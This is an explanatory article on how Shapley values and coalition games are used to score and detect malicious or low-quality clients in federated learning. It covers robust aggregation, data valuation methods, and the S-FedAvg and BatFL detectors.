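# Coalition games and Shapley values for detecting malicious clients in distributed learning

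## Distributed learning, malicious clients and coalition games

In distributed learning, many computers that each hold part of the data train one machine-learning model together. In its best-known form, federated learning, the participants (phones, hospitals, firms), usually called clients, keep their data and send only changes to the model, which a central server combines. This keeps the data private, but it also leaves the server with little evidence for detecting a client that misbehaves. A client that sends harmful changes can spoil the shared model or secretly alter it.

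One family of defences uses cooperative game theory, which studies groups of players who earn something together. The server treats the clients as players and measures how good a model each group of clients would produce. It then calculates each client's Shapley value, which is the average amount by which the model improves or worsens when that client joins a group. The server suspects clients with low values of being malicious. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the value in the early 1950s for sharing out gains, and it is not obvious that it can also be used to identify malicious clients.

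### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning together with an algorithm, federated averaging, that remains the standard starting point. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called weights. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction in which the weights must move for the error on that batch to fall, takes a small step that way, and goes on to the next batch, for one or more passes through its data. It then returns the new weights. (The difference between the new weights and the old ones is the client's update; since the server has the old weights, sending either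 comes to the same thing.) The server averages what comes back, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples:

new model = Σ (n_k / n) × w_k

Here w_k stands for the weights that client k returned, n_k for the number of examples it holds, and n for the total number of examples.

Averaging the weights of neural networks does not necessarily produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting weights, averaged them, and got a bad model. When the two models started from the same weights and trained on different data, their average had a lower error on the whole training set than either of them. In federated averaging, all clients in a round also start from the same model. The server may therefore be able to get a meaningful model by averaging the updates of any subset of clients, without asking any client to train again.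 Such a model is called a subset model.

McMahan and colleagues also stressed that what one person types or photographs does not represent the whole population, and in the extreme a client may hold examples of only one or two classes. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' data are not independent draws from one common distribution. The paper mentions clients that "send corrupted updates" but leaves them outside its scope. It also notes that the server does not need to identify who sent each update, so updates could be sent anonymously. However, finding the clients that send corrupted updates requires this information.

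### What a malicious client can send

A plain average offers no protection against a malicious client. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single client can force any average with fixed non-zero weights to take any value, provided it knows what the others send. For example, if four honest clients send +1 for a model parameter, an attacker can make the average of the five values −1 by sending −9.

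An attacker with this much freedom is called Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave arbitrarily. Under the usual assumptions, set out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), Byzantine machines may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and they may collude. In practice, an update of −9 among values of +1 is easy to spot, and detectors have to cope with subtler attacks.

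In the simplest attack, a client gives its training examples wrong labels, such as marking pictures of sevens as ones, and then trains exactly as the protocol requires. In a second attack, the client reverses the sign of its update, which moves the model away from the solution as far as an honest client's update would move it closer. Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025), in *FedSV*, single out this attack because it leaves the magnitude of the weights unchanged. A server that checks only the size of updates will not detect it, and detection becomes harder when the honest clients' data differ strongly.

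The third attack is the backdoor. The malicious client trains the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise. Otmani and colleagues regard backdoors as the most realistic threat to federated learning. Backdoors are also the hardest attack to detect by scoring clients on accuracy. Corrupted labels and reversed signs make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which the server can measure, but a well-made backdoor does not.

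### Robust averaging and where it fails

An older defence replaces the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot distort. Yin and colleagues analyse two such rules, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. With the first, the server sets each model weight to the median of the values the clients propose. With the second, it discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Both rules work well when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For a well-behaved class of loss functions, Yin and colleagues show that the error due to attackers under the trimmed mean grows only in proportion to the attackers' share of the clients, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors.

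Blanchard and colleagues propose Krum, a rule that works on whole updates. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of attackers that the rule must withstand. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then adopts the update with the smallest sum and discards the others. If the sum ran over all updates, colluding attackers could send enormous vectors that drag the centre of the whole collection far away, and one last attacker could submit that centre and have it selected. Krum's guarantee requires that n exceed 2f + 2, that the honest updates follow a common distribution, and that their scatter be small compared with the step they estimate.

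Both kinds of condition can fail. The condition on the number of attackers fails when half the clients are malicious. If ten of twenty updates cluster around one point and ten around another, the updates alone don't show which cluster is honest. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by taking the squared distance between an aggregation rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and dividing it by the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. With f attackers among n clients, the worst-case ratio is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule, and no rule keeps it finite unless n is greater than 2f. With twenty clients, this lower bound is one third for four attackers, 2 for eight and 4.5 for nine, and with ten attackers no rule can guarantee a finite ratio.

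The other condition, similar data, fails even when nobody attacks. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers an odd number of honest clients, about half of which hold the value +1 and the rest −1. The true mean is close to 0, but the median and Krum both give +1 or −1, because each returns one client's value. A rule that looks for outliers also treats a client with rare data as an outlier. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with twenty honest clients on data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the data differed from client to client, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, results of this kind mean that the model had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest.

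An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which the same paper introduces, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, giving that client's data far too much influence. With five malicious clients among twenty-five and non-IID data, accuracy fell to 37.33% with Krum and 64.27% with the median, but stayed at 92.73% with the plain average, which has no defence.

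Robust averaging can still work on varied data. Karimireddy and colleagues sort the updates into random buckets and average within each bucket before applying a rule such as Krum or the median, which makes the rule's inputs more alike. However, one attacker contaminates its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs rises. No such fix exists for the limit on the number of attackers, which applies to every rule that uses only the updates. A server that also holds a validation set, labelled examples on which it can test models, has further evidence, and coalition games are one way of using it.

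### Coalition games and the Shapley value

A coalition game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, or subset of the players. The empty coalition has value 0. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, describe the game for federated learning. The players are the dataset owners, and the value of a coalition is the performance, on a common test set, of a model trained on that coalition's data. Training a new model for every coalition is rarely practical, but a server can instead build a model for each coalition from updates it already has and test that.

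A client's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in value when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This number depends on who is there already. The first client to arrive turns an untrained model into one that works; the tenth, with much the same data, may add almost nothing. Shapley's solution, which he set out in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation in August 1951 and published in 1953, was to average over all the possibilities. Let the n clients join one at a time, in every possible order, and record what each adds on arrival. The Shapley value of client i is the mean of these records:

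φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and P is the set of clients that come before i in the given order. Many orders share the same set P, so one can group them and sum over coalitions:

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and s is the number of clients in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, because those members can be ordered in s! ways and the clients after i in (n − s − 1)! ways. The two formulas always give the same result. With either formula, the amount of computation needed for an exact result grows quickly, since each additional client doubles the number of coalitions.

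A game with three clients illustrates the formula. Clients A and B are honest, and C is malicious. The server measures accuracy in points above an untrained model, so the empty coalition has value 0, as the definition requires. A and B each yield 50 points alone, and C yields 0. A and B together yield 70, either of them with C yields only 30, and all three yield 60. The table lists what each client adds in each of the six possible joining orders.

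| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 20 | −10 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **35** | **35** | **−10** |

C's score of −10 clearly stands out, but it is milder than the 20-point harm C does to a single honest client. This is partly because C arrives first in two of the six orders, when there is no trained model to damage.

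### What the axioms guarantee

The case for the Shapley value over other scores is that, as Shapley proved, it is the only rule for dividing v(N), the value of the full set of clients N, that satisfies four conditions. Efficiency requires the clients' shares to add up to v(N); in the example, 35 + 35 − 10 = 60. Symmetry requires two clients who add the same amount to every coalition to receive the same share, as A and B do. The null player condition gives 0 to a client who never changes the value of any coalition. Additivity requires that if the server adds the value functions of two games with the same clients, each client's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. For instance, if v counts correct answers, a client's shares from two test sets add up to its share from the pooled set.

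These are conditions on the fair division of a gain. In the three-player game with which Rozemberczki and colleagues illustrate the definitions, every marginal contribution in every order is positive, so the only question is how much each player should get. The theorem also holds when contributions are negative. But none of the four conditions concerns whether a client is malicious, and two of them can help an attacker. If a client plants a backdoor that never alters accuracy on ordinary inputs in any coalition, the null player condition gives it a value of exactly 0, the same as a client that did nothing. In the mimic attack, a client copies an honest client's update. If both updates have equal weight in the average, the two clients are interchangeable in every coalition, and the symmetry condition gives them the same score, however high it is.

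Inferring malice from a low Shapley value is also unreliable, because an honest client with noisy or unusual data can lower the accuracy of the coalitions it joins. Rozemberczki and colleagues observe that Shapley values are generally hard to translate into actions. They ask whether a data point with twice the value of another is worth twice as much, and reply that the answer depends on having an interpretable game. Excluding a client is more drastic than paying it less, and v measures only performance, so a detector needs other information or assumptions to conclude that a client is malicious.

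### Leave-one-out and overlapping damage

A simpler option for the server is to remove one client from the full set and see whether the model improves. The difference v(N) − v(N \ {i}) is the leave-one-out value of client i. It requires only one additional subset model per client, and Rozemberczki and colleagues list it among the methods that preceded the Shapley value in data valuation. It works well in the game above. Without C the model has 70 points instead of 60, so C's leave-one-out value is −10, while A and B get 30 each.

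Leave-one-out valuation fails when one attacker's damage duplicates another's. Consider one honest client, A, and two malicious clients, M1 and M2. A alone yields 60 points. A with one or both attackers yields 20, because a single attacker already does all the damage, and any coalition without A yields 0. If the server removes M1 from the full set, the model stays at 20 because M2 is still there, so the leave-one-out value of M1 is 0. The same holds for M2. Removing both would raise the model from 20 points to 60, but a server that tests one removal at a time finds no reason to remove either attacker. The server also can't treat a value of 0 as a warning, because an honest client may get 0 too if another client duplicates its data.

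The Shapley value does reflect the attack, because it also takes small coalitions into account. M1 changes the value of a coalition only when it joins A alone, where it lowers the model's score from 60 to 20. The subset formula gives the coalition {A} a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so the value of M1 is −40/6, or about −6.7. M2 has the same value and A has about 33.3, so the three values add up to the 20 points of the full set. Two of the three clients are malicious, and at that proportion no rule that uses only the updates can offer a guarantee. The scores separate the honest client from the attackers only because the server can test models on data it trusts.

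The separation weakens as the number of attackers grows. If one or more attackers joining A always bring the model down to 20, each attacker harms a coalition only in orders where A comes first and that attacker second. With n clients in all, each attacker's Shapley value is therefore −40/(n(n − 1)). This is −2 with four attackers and about −0.4 with nine, although removing all nine would still improve the model by 40 points.

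## 2019 to 2020: scores designed for payment are tried on attackers

The researchers who first calculated Shapley values for training data wanted to know what the data were worth. If patients' records help a company build a diagnostic model, the patients may have a claim to part of the proceeds, and someone has to decide each patient's share. A record that makes the model worse gets a low or negative value. The same calculation can therefore help find bad data, and by 2020 one group had tried it on malicious clients.

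### Data Shapley and mislabelled examples

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) treats individual training examples as the players. The value of a coalition is again the test performance of a model trained on its data. Ghorbani and Zou call an example's Shapley value in this game its Data Shapley value. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits them with pioneering this use of the Shapley value, along with Jia and colleagues, who also published in 2019.

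Ghorbani and Zou require the null player, symmetry and additivity conditions but drop efficiency, so one can multiply all the values by the same constant. Someone paying for data has to choose that constant because it determines the total payout, but it isn't needed to find bad data because it doesn't change the ranking of the examples.

Ghorbani and Zou point out that wrong labels can be mistakes, but are also a simple way to poison a data set on purpose. They planted wrong labels in three collections: 600 among 3,000 messages for a spam filter, 100 among 1,000 photographs of flowers, and 100 among 1,000 pictures of shirts and T-shirts. They then estimated the value of every example and inspected the examples from the lowest value upward, which turned up the wrong labels early in all three collections. Leave-one-out values did reasonably well on the flowers, where the model was a logistic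 regression, but were hardly better than random inspection on the other two. This is probably because removing one example from a thousand barely changes a model, whereas adding it to a small coalition can make a measurable difference.

Corrupted inputs had a similar effect. Ghorbani and Zou added white noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The stronger the noise, the less valuable these images were compared with the clean ones.

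However, a low value did not always mean that the data were faulty. In another experiment, the players were 22 health centres across the UK, each contributing its patients' records to a model that predicts disease. This resembles the federated game because each player is an institution with its own data set. For colon cancer, the centre in Nottingham received a clearly negative value. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that its patients differed from the general population. Age was the strongest predictor of the disease in the whole data set, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly. A server that excluded every client with a negative value would have excluded this centre, apparently because its patients were unusual.

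The values also depend on the type of model. Ghorbani and Zou scored the 22 centres for ten cancers with three learning methods and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 between logistic regression and random forests (a method that combines many decision trees). It averaged 0.32 between logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour method, and was −0.17 for one cancer. A centre with the same data could therefore rank near the bottom under one method and much higher under another.

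Although Ghorbani and Zou designed Data Shapley values for payment, they did not propose paying people exactly according to those values. They considered the values more useful for the insight they give into data.

### Sharing profit among federated clients

Data Shapley assumes that someone holds all the data and can retrain the model on any subset. In federated learning, each retraining takes many rounds in which clients have to participate. A company with n clients would need 2ⁿ − 2 runs beyond the one that trains its final model, which is 30 extra runs for five clients and 1,022 for ten.

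In *Profit Allocation for Federated Learning* (2019), Song, Tong and Wei avoided the extra runs by building subset models from the updates that clients already send. They proposed two ways to do this and refined the work with Zhou in a chapter of Yang, Fan and Yu's *Federated Learning* (2020).

In the one-round method, the server keeps a separate model for every coalition, and each starts from the shared model's initial weights. After each round, the server adds the average update of a coalition's members to that coalition's model. When training ends, it tests all the models and calculates one set of Shapley values. However, clients compute their updates from the shared model, which contains everyone's contributions, so an update from a late round no longer reflects only the client's own data.

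The multi-round method computes new Shapley values in every round. For each coalition, the server adds the coalition's average update to the current shared model and tests the result. It uses these tests to calculate the clients' Shapley values for that round, then divides them by their sum so that the shares add up to 1. The final score is a sum over the rounds, weighted by λ, λ², λ³ and so on, where λ is between 0 and 1, so early rounds count more. Wei and colleagues justify this weighting by the growing influence of all the data sets on the shared model. The version they added in 2020 also multiplies each round's shares by the shared model's accuracy, because little can be learned about who contributes from a model with random initial weights, and it skips late rounds whose weight is negligible.

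The method's handling of negative values shows that it was meant for payment. If the shared model performs badly at the beginning and some clients get negative values, Wei and colleagues give all clients the same value. This is a sensible way to avoid negative payments, but it discards the scores that might have helped a server identify malicious clients.

Wei and colleagues did experiment with bad data. In one setting, five clients held equal numbers of handwritten digits, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the labels changed. They measured how closely the fast methods reproduced the exact Shapley values, not whether the clients with the most wrong labels ranked last. The one-round method became noticeably less accurate with noisy labels, while the 2020 version remained close to the exact values. Across all their settings, the fast methods ran 2 to 14 times faster than the alternatives that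 retrain models.

Wang, Dang and Zhou (2019), in *Measure Contribution of Participants in Federated Learning*, came to the problem from the insurance industry, where insurers and other companies may want to build a model together. They distinguish two situations. If the clients hold different features of the same people, as an insurer and an online shop might, they use Shapley values and treat all the features of one company as a single player. If the clients hold the same features of different people, which is the situation that matters for detecting malicious clients, they use deletion. The server removes one client's data, retrains the model, and measures how much the predictions change:

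influence of client k = (1/n) × Σ |ŷ_j − ŷ_j′|

Here ŷ_j is the prediction for record j by the model trained on all data, ŷ_j′ is the prediction after removing client k, and n is the number of records.

This is a form of leave-one-out, but because of the absolute value it measures only the size of a client's influence, not its direction. The formula also doesn't use the correct answers, so a client that improves a thousand predictions receives the same credit as one that spoils a thousand by the same amount. Wang, Dang and Zhou tested the method on cervical-cancer data split evenly among five simulated clients, none of them malicious. The measure may be adequate for paying trusted clients, but a malicious client that altered the model substantially would have one of the highest influence scores.

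### The federated Shapley value

In the schemes described so far, every client takes part throughout, but in federated averaging the server picks a random fraction of the clients each round. In *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020) argue that this random selection breaks two assumptions behind the ordinary Shapley value.

The first assumption is that every coalition can be evaluated. If clients A and B never take part in the same round, the server has no updates from both that start from the same model, so it cannot build a model for that pair. It could ask the clients for more training, but with many clients this would require too much communication. The second assumption is that a coalition's value does not depend on the order in which its members contribute. In federated learning it does, because each round builds on the result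 of the previous one. Many training schemes also take smaller steps as training proceeds, so the same data change the model less in a late round than in an early one.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues therefore define a separate game for each round. The players are only the clients that the server has picked for that round, and the starting point is the shared model as the earlier rounds have left it. Let I_t be the set of clients in round t, let m be their number, and let v_t(S) be the performance of the model that results when the server adds only the updates of coalition S to the current shared model. The value of client i in round t is then

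φ_t(i) = Σ [s! (m − s − 1)! / m!] × [v_t(S ∪ {i}) − v_t(S)]

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with the clients of one round in place of all clients. For the empty coalition, v_t is the performance of the shared model before the round. A client that does not take part in round t gets φ_t(i) = 0. The federated Shapley value of client i is the sum over all T rounds:

φ(i) = φ_1(i) + φ_2(i) + … + φ_T(i)

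The federated Shapley value requires testing far fewer models than the ordinary one. With 100 clients, the ordinary value involves 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions. If only ten clients take part in each of 25 rounds, the federated value involves 25 × 2¹⁰, or 25,600, and Wang, Rausch and colleagues reduce the work further by random sampling. Clients only have to send their usual updates. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) describes summing round-wise Shapley values as a widely adopted approach and traces it to these papers of 2019 and 2020.

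Wang, Rausch and colleagues prove that the new value is the only one that satisfies versions of the four conditions. Efficiency now holds round by round, so the values in each round add up to the shared model's improvement in that round. If accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, the clients of that round share 4 percentage points. When the values are summed over all rounds, the intermediate accuracies cancel out, leaving the total improvement from the untrained to the final model. Additivity carries over because a sum of additive values is additive.

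The symmetry and null player conditions also apply to each round separately. Two clients with identical data receive the same value for a round in which both take part, but their totals can differ if one takes part only in round 1 and the other only in round 20. The definition also gives clients credit for repairing damage. If an attacker lowers the accuracy by 5 points in one round and the next round restores it, the clients in that next round share 5 points that they would not have received without the attack. A malicious client among them may share in this credit.

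### Tests on noisy labels and backdoors

Wang, Rausch and colleagues then tested whether low values identify bad clients. They used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The server normally picked ten of the 100 clients at random in each round. On MNIST each client held 600 images, chosen at random in the IID version. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut the list into blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so a typical client had images of two digits. After 25 rounds the shared model reached up to 97% accuracy on the IID data and up to 92% on the non-IID data. On CIFAR-10 it reached up to 77% and 70% respectively after 200 rounds.

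For comparison they also calculated each client's leave-one-out value among the clients of each round and added up the results over all rounds.

In the first test, 20 of the 100 clients had noisy labels. The noise was mild, affecting 10% of the labels on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. The experimenters ranked the clients by value and inspected them from the lowest up. Inspecting 20 clients at random would find four noisy ones on average, while a perfect ranking would put all 20 at the bottom.

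The Shapley and leave-one-out rankings performed about equally well with IID data, but the Shapley ranking was better with non-IID data. Wang, Rausch and colleagues suspect that with non-IID data each client's model fits its own few classes too closely and drifts from the shared model, so even honest clients have low accuracy. The leave-one-out value compares each client only with the full group of the other nine, which makes it harder to tell the noisy clients from the rest.

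In the second test, the attacker controlled 30% of the clients and mixed 20 backdoor images into every training batch of 64. The trigger for MNIST was a small pattern of pixels, and the trigger for CIFAR-10 was a background wall with vertical stripes, which occurs naturally in some photographs. The Shapley ranking exposed the compromised clients more effectively than the leave-one-out ranking.

The ranking succeeded even though the values measured only accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is probably because the compromised clients devoted almost a third of each batch to the backdoor, which left them less to teach the model about ordinary images. Wang, Rausch and colleagues report that these clients tended to contribute little to the main task, but that with non-IID data some honest clients also contributed little, which made the compromised ones harder to find. The ranking therefore detected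 a side effect of the attack, and none of the experiments included an attacker who tried to avoid that side effect by improving ordinary accuracy as much as an honest client does.

The random choice of clients may also have affected the rankings, because a client's score depends partly on how often the server happens to pick it. With ten clients picked in each of 25 rounds, a client takes part 2.5 times on average, and about 7% never take part. In a third experiment, Wang, Rausch and colleagues noticed that clients that took part throughout training tended to have higher scores. Clients that took part only a few times were more likely to have negative scores with non-IID data than with IID data.

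They acted on the scores only in the third experiment. They trained a model, calculated the values, and then repeated the training with the same choice of clients in each round but left out a fraction of them, starting with those of lowest value. None of the clients was malicious. On MNIST with IID data, the Shapley ranking led to better models than leave-one-out or random exclusion. With non-IID data, where it had been best at finding noisy clients, it still beat random exclusion, but leave-one-out did better when only a small fraction of clients was left out. Both rankings performed worse on CIFAR-10. Wang, Rausch and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-10 having fewer redundant images, which makes leaving out a client more likely to lose useful information.

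### Why early rounds dominate, and what normalising changes

The values in each round add up to that round's improvement, so the rounds with large improvements, usually the early ones, count most in the total. An untrained model recognises about one digit in ten. The first few rounds may raise this to well over half, while a round near the end may add a fraction of a percentage point. Wang, Rausch and colleagues observed on MNIST that the contributions shrank as training went on. In *GTG-Shapley*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) used ten clients with non-IID digits and also found that accuracy gains differed markedly between rounds. They noted that the pattern may vary with the task and the data.

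An invented example with two rounds shows how this can mislead a detector. Clients A, B and M take part in an early round that raises accuracy by 50 points, and clients C, D and N take part in a late round that raises it by 0.4 points. M and N are malicious, and each has the lowest value in its round. Wang, Rausch and colleagues propose dividing each round's values by their norm before adding them up. The last column does this with the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which is 30 for the early round and about 0.47 for the late one.

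| Client | Round | Federated Shapley value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | early | 20 | 0.67 |
| B (honest) | early | 20 | 0.67 |
| M (malicious) | early | 10 | 0.33 |
| C (honest) | late | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| D (honest) | late | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| N (malicious) | late | −0.2 | −0.43 |

A server that inspects clients in order of their federated Shapley values, lowest first, reaches N first, then the honest clients C and D, and only then M. M's value is more than thirty times C's only because there was more to gain in the early round. After normalisation, the two malicious clients, M and N, have the two lowest scores.

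In the experiments, normalising made the noisy clients much easier to separate from the others and considerably improved backdoor detection. It helped both the leave-one-out values and the Shapley values, which suggests that the unequal weight of the rounds was a problem regardless of which score was used.

Normalisation breaks two of the conditions. Efficiency fails because the normalised values no longer add up to the model's improvement. In the example they total about 2.5, while the model gained 50.4 points. A server could rescale them to any total, but they would still not be shares of the gain that each client helped to produce. C would receive almost as much as A, although the round in which C took part contributed less than a hundredth of the improvement. Additivity also fails. If the server adds a value function to itself, every coalition's value doubles, and additivity requires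 every client's score to double too. But the norm also doubles, so the normalised scores stay the same.

This loss matters when the score is used to set payments, but not when it is used to detect malicious clients. A client who is paid for its contribution can reasonably demand that payments correspond to the gain in accuracy, and under that rule a client from a productive early round deserves more. But the size of a round's improvement does not help the server identify malicious clients, because the server chose at random when each client took part. The server needs to compare each client with others that started from the same model. The score that detected bad clients best therefore did not satisfy the conditions for fair payment.

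Normalising gives a late round the same weight as an early one, even when the late values are mostly measurement error. On a validation set of 1,000 images, the late round's gain of 0.4 points in the example corresponds to four images, and a different sample of images might have reversed the order of the clients. Wang, Rausch and colleagues left a closer analysis of such variants to future work. Normalising also does not provide a threshold for exclusion. M's score is still positive at 0.33, so a server that excluded only clients with negative scores would keep M.

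## 2021: the first coalition games built to find bad clients

In 2020 Wang and colleagues ranked clients by their Shapley values, but only after training, when a bad client had already affected the model. In 2021 two groups designed coalition games mainly to deal with bad clients. *Game of Gradients* (Nagalapatti and Narayanam, 2021) is designed to keep out clients with useless or wrongly labelled data, and its server uses the Shapley values from each round to choose clients for later rounds. *BatFL* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2021) is designed to find attackers who plant backdoors in models for health care.

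### How S-FedAvg scores and selects clients

Nagalapatti and Narayanam call their algorithm S-FedAvg, short for Shapley-value-based federated averaging. The server keeps a relevance score for every client and is more likely to pick clients with high scores. The experiments use ten clients, each with a starting score of 1/10, and the server picks five of them in each of 100 rounds.

Each round is a separate game, as with the federated Shapley value, and the players are the five clients' updates. A coalition's value is the accuracy of its subset model on the validation set. The server estimates the Shapley values from ten random joining orders.

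Five clients can join in 120 orders. Nagalapatti and Narayanam note that they could have gone through all of them but used ten to see whether the method still works with rough estimates. Sampling ten orders does not necessarily save time, because five clients form only 31 non-empty coalitions. A server that stores its results can calculate exact values from 31 tests plus a value for the empty coalition, while ten orders run through 50 coalitions, counting repeats.

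After each round the server updates the scores of the five clients:

new score = 0.75 × old score + 0.25 × Shapley value

The other five keep the scores they had. A client's latest Shapley value therefore has a weight of 0.25 in its score, the one before it about 0.19, and the one before that about 0.14. Because the score is a running average, whereas the federated Shapley value is a sum, a client with positive values no longer gains simply by taking part more often.

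To choose the clients for the next round, the server converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of client k = exp(score of k) / Σ exp(score of j)

The sum runs over all clients. Every client's selection probability is above zero, so S-FedAvg never permanently excludes a client. A client with a low score may be selected again, and its score rises if its update then proves useful.

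### The test with mislabelled digits

Nagalapatti and Narayanam tested the method on a task in which the server's model has to recognise only even digits. Six of the ten clients hold correctly labelled even digits, and the other four hold odd digits with even labels, such as ones marked as zeros and sevens marked as eights. Each client has only one or two classes, so the data are non-IID. The server has about 5,000 even digits, of which it uses 1,000 for validation and the rest for the final test.

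With plain federated averaging, the four mislabelled clients out of ten made the model's accuracy unstable over the 100 rounds. Training went smoothly when all ten clients held correct even digits, and also under S-FedAvg with the four bad clients present. The scores fluctuated, but the six good clients consistently scored higher than the four bad ones. This is encouraging, because a detector can mistake honest clients with only one or two classes for bad ones.

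The test was easier than the earlier ones in one respect, because every label of a bad client was wrong and every image showed a digit that the server's model was not meant to recognise. Wang and colleagues had changed 10% of a noisy client's digit labels. The experiment compares S-FedAvg with plain averaging but not with a robust rule such as Krum, so it does not show whether the coalition game was needed to keep training stable.

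### Scores for single classes and corrected labels

A hospital network may have few examples of a rare disease and want to know which members can supply more. For such cases, Nagalapatti and Narayanam score each client separately for each class, using only the validation images of that class. In their example, clients that held images of the digit 2 scored higher for that class than clients without them. The gap was wider when none of the ten clients had mislabelled data.

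Class-specific scores also show contributions that the overall score can hide. Accuracy on the whole validation set is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by the number of images in each class. Because Shapley values are additive, a client's overall value in a round is the same weighted average of its class-specific values. If a class makes up 2% of the validation set and a client has a value of 0.5 for it, that class adds only 0.01 to the client's overall value. A server that uses only overall scores may therefore give a low rank to its best source of data for that class.

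Some clients may have good images but use the wrong labels consistently, for instance because client and server number the classes differently. Nagalapatti and Narayanam propose correcting such clients:

1. The server runs S-FedAvg until the model's validation accuracy has varied by less than 2% for at least five rounds.
2. It alerts the clients it suspects and sends them the model with its accuracy for each class.
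3. Each alerted client runs the model on its own images, one label at a time, and finds the class that the model predicts most often.
4. If the share of images assigned to that class is higher than the model's accuracy for the class, the client changes the label.
5. The client reports the correction, and the server can then raise its score to the average of all clients.

To test this, Nagalapatti and Narayanam swapped the labels 2 and 4 in one client's data. S-FedAvg gave the client a low score. In round 17 the client ran the shared model on its images labelled 2, found that the model mostly predicted 4, and corrected the labels. The resulting model performed better than the one trained with S-FedAvg alone, which had made little use of the client's data.

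### Irrelevance and malice

Nagalapatti and Narayanam call a client irrelevant if its updates harm the shared model's performance. They define the term by the updates' effect because the server cannot see how a client produces them. The causes they list are wrong labels, outliers, noisy inputs and data that do not match the server's task. In their main example, hospitals train a drug discovery model together, and some of the clinical records may be noisy. Nobody in this example wants to harm the model, and none of the experiments includes an attacker.

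Many malicious clients would be irrelevant under this definition. A client that reverses the sign of its update lowers accuracy, so its score should fall. But the definition also covers honest hospitals with poor-quality records, and it misses an attacker whose updates improve accuracy on ordinary inputs while planting a backdoor. S-FedAvg would classify this attacker as relevant and select it more often.

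The method was designed for honest clients, most clearly in its label correction, which relies on the client to inspect its own data and report truthfully. A malicious client could report a correction without changing anything, and a server that believed the report would raise the client's score to the average.

The running average also makes a client's score slow to reflect an attack. Suppose a client has earned a score of 0.2 by behaving well and then starts sending updates with a Shapley value of −0.1. Its score falls to 0.125 after the first harmful round and becomes negative only after the fourth. This slow decline is reasonable for an honest client that has had one bad round. But the scores affect only later selections, and S-FedAvg has no step that removes a harmful update in the round it arrives. With plain averaging, one such update can ruin the model.

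Later descriptions have blurred the distinction between irrelevant and malicious clients. In *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025) write that S-FedAvg filters out "irrelevant or malicious data", citing another publication for the method. They describe *Game of Gradients* as a defence against irrelevant or low-quality data, which is closer to what Nagalapatti and Narayanam tested. The confusion has some basis in *Game of Gradients*, which discusses Krum, a defence against attackers, as earlier work on detecting irrelevant clients.

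### BatFL and the dispute over what it left open

Xi and colleagues set out to find attackers with BatFL, which they presented in June 2021 at a symposium on quality of service. Its full title refers to backdoor detection for federated learning in e-health. (*BATFL*, published by Kumar, Agrawal and Singh in 2023, is a different paper.) Shaofeng Li and Haojin Zhu, who co-wrote the BatFL paper, later wrote a book with two other researchers, *Backdoor Attacks against Learning-Based Algorithms* (2024). Its fifth chapter covers backdoor attacks on federated e-health systems and a method that uses the Shapley value to identify the attackers.

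The choice of value function matters even more for BatFL than for S-FedAvg, because a well-made backdoor hardly affects accuracy on ordinary inputs. The book's preface and table of contents do not give BatFL's value function or the threshold below which the server treats a client as an attacker. For these details and the test results, one has to consult the conference paper or the chapter itself.

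Otmani and colleagues, who presented their own detector, FedSV, in June 2024, criticised BatFL on these points. They credit BatFL with proposing a coalition game and the Shapley value for detecting malicious clients, but write that "no study has been carried out" on how to calculate the values or how they were used for detection. It is unclear whether they mean all research on the subject or only BatFL.

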